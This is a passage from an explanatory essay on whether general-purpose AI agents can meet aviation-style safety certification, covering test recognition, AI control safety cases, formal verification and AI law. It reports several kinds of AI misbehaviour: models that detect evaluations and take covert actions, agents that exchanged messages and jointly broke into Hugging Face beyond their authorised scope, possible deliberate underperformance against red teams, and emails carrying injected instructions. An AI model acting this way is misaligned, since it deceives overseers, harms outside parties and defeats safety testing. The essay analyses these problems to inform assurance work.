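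The British and UN standards compare the machine with a careful driver, whereas Waymo's figures compare it with an average one. Nobody has good mileage data for careful drivers alone, but even if their rate of injury crashes were only a third of the average, Waymo's would be about half of theirs. Its record on injuries might therefore meet the stricter standard in the cities where it drives, but its record on deaths is too short to meet either.

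## Whether general-purpose AI agents can meet the same standard

A driverless taxi does one job, so each journey is some evidence about the next. But a general-purpose AI agent may answer letters and then rewrite a company's software. Most such agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained first on enormous amounts of text and then to follow instructions. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or running a program, and feeds the results back to the model.

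Suppose the company operating the freight aircraft gives an agent access to its email, a weather service, the booking system and the flight-planning software. A dispatcher types "Get the vaccines to the hospital by morning" and goes home. The agent chooses the route, the fuel, the cargo and the departure time, though it doesn't steer the aircraft.

EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 would not cover every general-purpose AI agent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes the draft's statement that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any job, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". EASA's own announcement of the draft doesn't include this exclusion.

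EASA does not exclude language models as such. In 2024 it left them for later issues of its guidance, and the June draft includes them. According to the same essay, a developer could use an off-the-shelf model, within strict limits on how much harm its failure could cause. A language model that only transcribes weather reports has a narrow job that EASA could assess. If the same model planned flights, wrote to airports and rearranged bookings, it would be much closer to what the agency excludes.

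### Conditions that no longer hold

Engineers could list distances, backgrounds and lighting for the traffic detector, then count the images for each combination, but they have no comparable list for the dispatch agent. If the agent chooses among 20 actions at each of 30 steps, it can produce 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, sequences of actions. Its inputs are even harder to bound, because an email can contain anything, including a stranger's instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the dispatcher.

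EASA treats the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which a system is meant to work, as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least check that the system was working in those conditions. "Ordinary business correspondence" is too vague a condition to check. The freight company could set checkable limits by letting the agent choose only among ten approved routes and send only standard messages, but it would then have little reason to use a general-purpose agent.

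The agent also lacks a written specification. The dispatcher's request doesn't forbid the agent from cancelling another hospital's delivery or telling an airport that the flight is an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, but these are in ordinary language and leave much to judgement.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) explains why longer instructions may not be enough. She describes a chemical company that moved its plant's monitoring into a central control room and got less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been noticing trouble from smells and sounds as they walked around. Such knowledge is often not written down, so it is missing from specifications, and the text used to train language models contains little of it.

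The agent also isn't a fixed system, even if its developer freezes the weights. Shaw recalls that on 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its program months earlier and treated the new file merely as data. An agent's behaviour depends on data in the same way. The freight company can freeze the agent's instructions and list of tools, but not the emails and web pages that the agent reads. EASA warns that AI systems may also be sensitive to updates to the model itself.

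Shaw argues that generative AI limits assurance to statements of probability. She borrows the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct". In Valiant's theory, a learning method should produce a low error rate with high probability:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε at 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, at least 95 of every 100 training runs would produce a model that is wrong in at most 1 case in 100. The guarantee depends on future cases coming from the same source as the training examples.

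The FAA's limits are themselves probabilities, so being able to give only a probability of failure does not rule out certification. But a failure rate per flight hour is useful because engineers can specify the conditions the aircraft will fly in. An error rate per task is of little use when the tasks range from correcting a spelling mistake to planning a flight through a storm. The freight company could calculate a useful rate for one kind of task, such as planning the hospital flight, but would have to repeat the work for each other kind.

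### Tests that the model can recognise

Anyone relying on test results also assumes that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption with software that switched on its diesel cars' full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

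A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

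Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI showed in September 2025 that test results can change when a model recognises it is being tested. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested them again in more than 180 settings.

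| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

In their reasoning, the models often wrote that their behaviour was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made such reasoning more common, and increased when they made it less common. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from the models recognising the tests.

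A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a fraction q of the tasks it treats as real, and never breaks it in those it treats as tests. It correctly recognises a fraction a of the tests and mistakes a fraction b of real tasks for tests. Then

measured rate = (1 − a)q

actual rate = (1 − b)q

If a model commits violations only when it believes a task is real, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests but mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, its violation rate in real use is nine times the rate measured in testing. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 tests without a violation normally support a claim of fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 tasks. For this model, they would support only a claim of fewer than about 1 in 110. If the model recognised every test, even a perfect test record would leave its violation rate in real use unknown.

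More than one company has met this difficulty. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from the company's automated audits. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model sometimes misbehaved more. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in early testing of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

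Those percentages count only what a model writes down, and recognising a test might affect its behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A threshold is sensible, but a developer could meet it by training a model not to mention tests, even if the model still recognises them.

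Under the same guidelines, automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If a grader rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model might learn to write it while continuing to cheat, and people who monitor the reasoning would lose a useful warning. Developers could also build tests from customers' real tasks, with their permission, which should make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested. However, a replayed task still needs a simulated reply to every email the agent decides to send.

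### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had been exchanging messages. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

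If each agent had an independent 1 in 10 chance of joining, about 120 of the 1,200 would have joined, and a total near 700 would have been practically impossible. Whatever led one agent to join evidently affected many others. A company that uses a second copy of a model to check the first therefore has little reason to treat their failures as independent and multiply the probabilities.

The incident also exposed a difference from flight testing. Test pilots can keep an unproven aircraft over empty country, where a crash endangers few people besides the crew, whereas the evaluation of the agents harmed a company that was not taking part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that OpenAI should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors its most advanced models in most settings.

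OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

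This supports testing, because the results stopped a commercially valuable release. A failed test shows that a model can leave its authorised scope, while a pass is less informative because the model may have recognised the test. If a later version of Astra passes, OpenAI will also need evidence that the model's behaviour in use has changed. The company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy an agency.

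### Safety cases for AI developers

Safety cases have attracted AI developers partly because they don't require a particular kind of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why each one is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. The argument depends on whether the developer deploys the model through its own servers or publishes the weights, because it can cut off a customer's access but can't recall weights that people have copied.

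The UK government's AI Security Institute has outlined such arguments. One kind is that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. For example, the freight company could argue that its agent can't send an aircraft into a storm because it has no way to submit a flight plan. Another kind, called a control argument, is that safeguards would stop the agent even if it tried to do harm.

Korbak and colleagues, in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), work through a control argument for an agent that might leak data from the company using it. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, changes the agent so that it tries to leak the data. If none of 300 realistic attempts succeeds, the zero-failure rule supports a claim that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 would succeed. The argument also requires the red team to draw out the model's full ability, and the safeguards to work as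 well in use as in the test.

This approach partly avoids the problem of agents recognising tests. The developer no longer has to infer good intentions from good behaviour, because the red team makes the agent attack. But an agent could still attack less skilfully than it can, and the developer would then overestimate the safeguards. The estimate is also for a single attempt, so an agent that made 1,000 attempts might succeed several times unless the company shut it down after the first.

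OpenAI has gone furthest in applying the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A dangerous agent can do harm during training, as the summer's incident showed, so starting the approval process at release is too late.

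Besides the measures on test recognition, the guidelines recommend checking training tasks for ways to cheat and keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards. They also recommend a monitoring system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews when a system moves from research to use by its own staff, and again when it moves to release. OpenAI's internal advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

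OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex, unplanned behaviour. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not deployment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties AI safety cases to a given context. An argument that a training run is safe therefore gives the freight company little evidence about whether the finished model can plan its flights. The company would need its own argument about its tools, its staff and the people who might send it false emails. It could use the developer's evidence, but only if the developer disclosed enough of it.

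### The warning from critical systems

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0, think AI developers have taken too little from the engineering of critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, usually around the model. They also find that developers say too little about which risks are tolerable and that developers' methods lack theories to support predictions about behaviour.

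They stress that a critical system needs much more confidence than an everyday one. Suppose the dispatch agent handles one task an hour and takes a covert action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, the rate measured for o3 after training. It would take one covert action every 250 hours, on average. The limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion hours, four million times stricter. The comparison is harsh, because Apollo and OpenAI designed their tests to provoke covert actions and few such actions would cause a catastrophe. Even if only one covert action in a thousand caused a catastrophe, the agent would still exceed the limit by a factor of 4,000.

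They propose relying on the model as little as possible. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on the Chinese words for safety and security, summarises their view as a shift from "safe AI" to the safe use of AI. Engineers put run-time monitors and simpler components around the model, then argue that the whole deployed system is safe. For the freight company, conventional software could reject any flight plan with too little fuel, too much cargo or a route through closed airspace.

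This works well for flight plans, whose dangerous features engineers can express in numbers, but badly for the agent's emails. No simple program can tell whether a message to an airport is misleading, and a second language model used to judge it would need its own evidence of reliability.

Attackers complicate the argument further. Zhao reports Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between safety, which concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security, which concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. A security failure can cause a safety failure. If an attacker used a false software update to change how a driverless car detects obstacles, a safety case that covered only accidental faults would fail. An agent that reads strangers' emails gives attackers an easier route, since they may not need to alter any software.

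A guard can also fail because its information is out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the agent's memory still contains the record of the successful check. The agent might submit the new version relying on its check of the old one.

Under their rule, a sound guard accepts an action only if it would be permissible in every situation that fits what the guard has observed. Suppose the dispatch agent recorded "route clear" at six in the evening and wants to send the aircraft at nine. If the guard sees only that record, it cannot rule out a change in the forecast since then, so it must refuse. If it can also see that no newer forecast exists, it can accept the record as current. A cautious guard with poor information will refuse many harmless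 actions, so the freight company has to give it the observations that separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

The method is exact, but the user must write the hardest part of the specification. Alglave and Cousot assume somebody supplies the relevant facts about the world, the meaning of each message and the policy on what the agent may do. Their worked example is a small passport application. A developer could specify all this for ten approved freight routes, but hardly for every task the company might give a general-purpose agent.

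### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to go further than guards of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

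For the freight company, the world model would cover the aircraft, fuel, weather and airspace. The specification might require the probability of running out of fuel to stay below one in a billion per flight. The agent would propose a plan, and the company would carry it out only if the verifier could prove that the plan met the limit.

The best argument for this design is that nobody has to trust the agent. A simple program can check a proof about a plan, even though finding a good plan may take great skill. A more capable agent would make the design more useful, because it could find better plans and help to write the proofs. A plan proved safe is safe according to the world model, whether or not the agent recognised that it was being tested.

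Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs concern symbols, while the dangers people fear most from AI are physical, biological and social. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require accurate data on the starting conditions and a far better model of the sequence's effects on the human body than biologists have. Dickson doubts that AI will soon remove these obstacles. He adds that anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, but a guarantee about a physical machine is only as reliable as the latest inspection.

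Supporters reply that engineers build reliable bridges from approximate models by adding safety margins. The guard on a DNA synthesiser could permit only sequences that biologists already have good reason to think harmless, so it wouldn't need to predict the effect of every sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow world models that express uncertainty or deliberately overestimate danger.

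The reply is good where refusing is cheap and people can describe in advance what to permit. It doesn't make an incomplete world model complete. The probability of harm is at most

P(harm according to the world model) + P(the model omits something that matters)

If a proof puts the chance of failure at one in a billion when the world model is right, but the model omits something important on 1 flight in 1,000, the overall chance of failure can only be guaranteed to be below about 1 in 1,000 per flight. The developer has to estimate from experience how often the model omits something important, as with any other proof about a machine.

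Dickson's objection therefore rules out a guarantee for an agent that may do anything anywhere, but not proofs for narrow tasks. The freight company could reasonably ask for a proof that a flight plan leaves enough fuel under stated winds, but it has no comparable way to specify an honest email. Dalrymple and colleagues might eventually narrow that gap, but they would first have to get people to agree on a mathematical description of honesty.

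### What the law requires developers to show

Laws on advanced AI models require good behaviour, documents and outside scrutiny. The table compares the main measures in Europe and California with a voluntary American agreement. It shows the two California bills as legislators introduced them in 2025.

| Measure | Demonstrated behaviour | Documented process | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer must test the riskiest models, and the European Commission may test them too | Yes | No general duty, but a code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
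| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No set test | Yes, with published plans and incident reports | No |
| California SB 813 | Depends on the certifying body | Depends on the certifying body | Yes, for developers who seek certification |
| California AB 1405 | No | Rules for auditors | Regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire them |
| White House accord | No set test | Internal controls and a board committee | Yes, but voluntary |

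The EU AI Act gives the authorities the strongest powers over how AI systems behave. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, have independent experts evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

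California's act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that acts outside its authorised scope, as long as it had published an honest, adequate plan and followed it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit both the Californian and European rules. It covers models that the company has released and, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight, some models used only inside the company. Covering internal models matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

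SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. As in aircraft certification, an outside body would make a finding. But certification would be optional, and certifiers competing for developers' business might set easy standards. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

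On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It cannot be enforced in court, but it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

None of these measures sets a maximum failure rate or requires an authority to approve a model before release, as the FAA must approve an aircraft type. Outside audits could still help if auditors did more than examine paperwork. They could choose test tasks the developer had not seen, compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, and check whether the developer had reported its failures. The European Commission already has the power to run its own evaluations, but a model may detect the Commission's tests as easily as the developer's.
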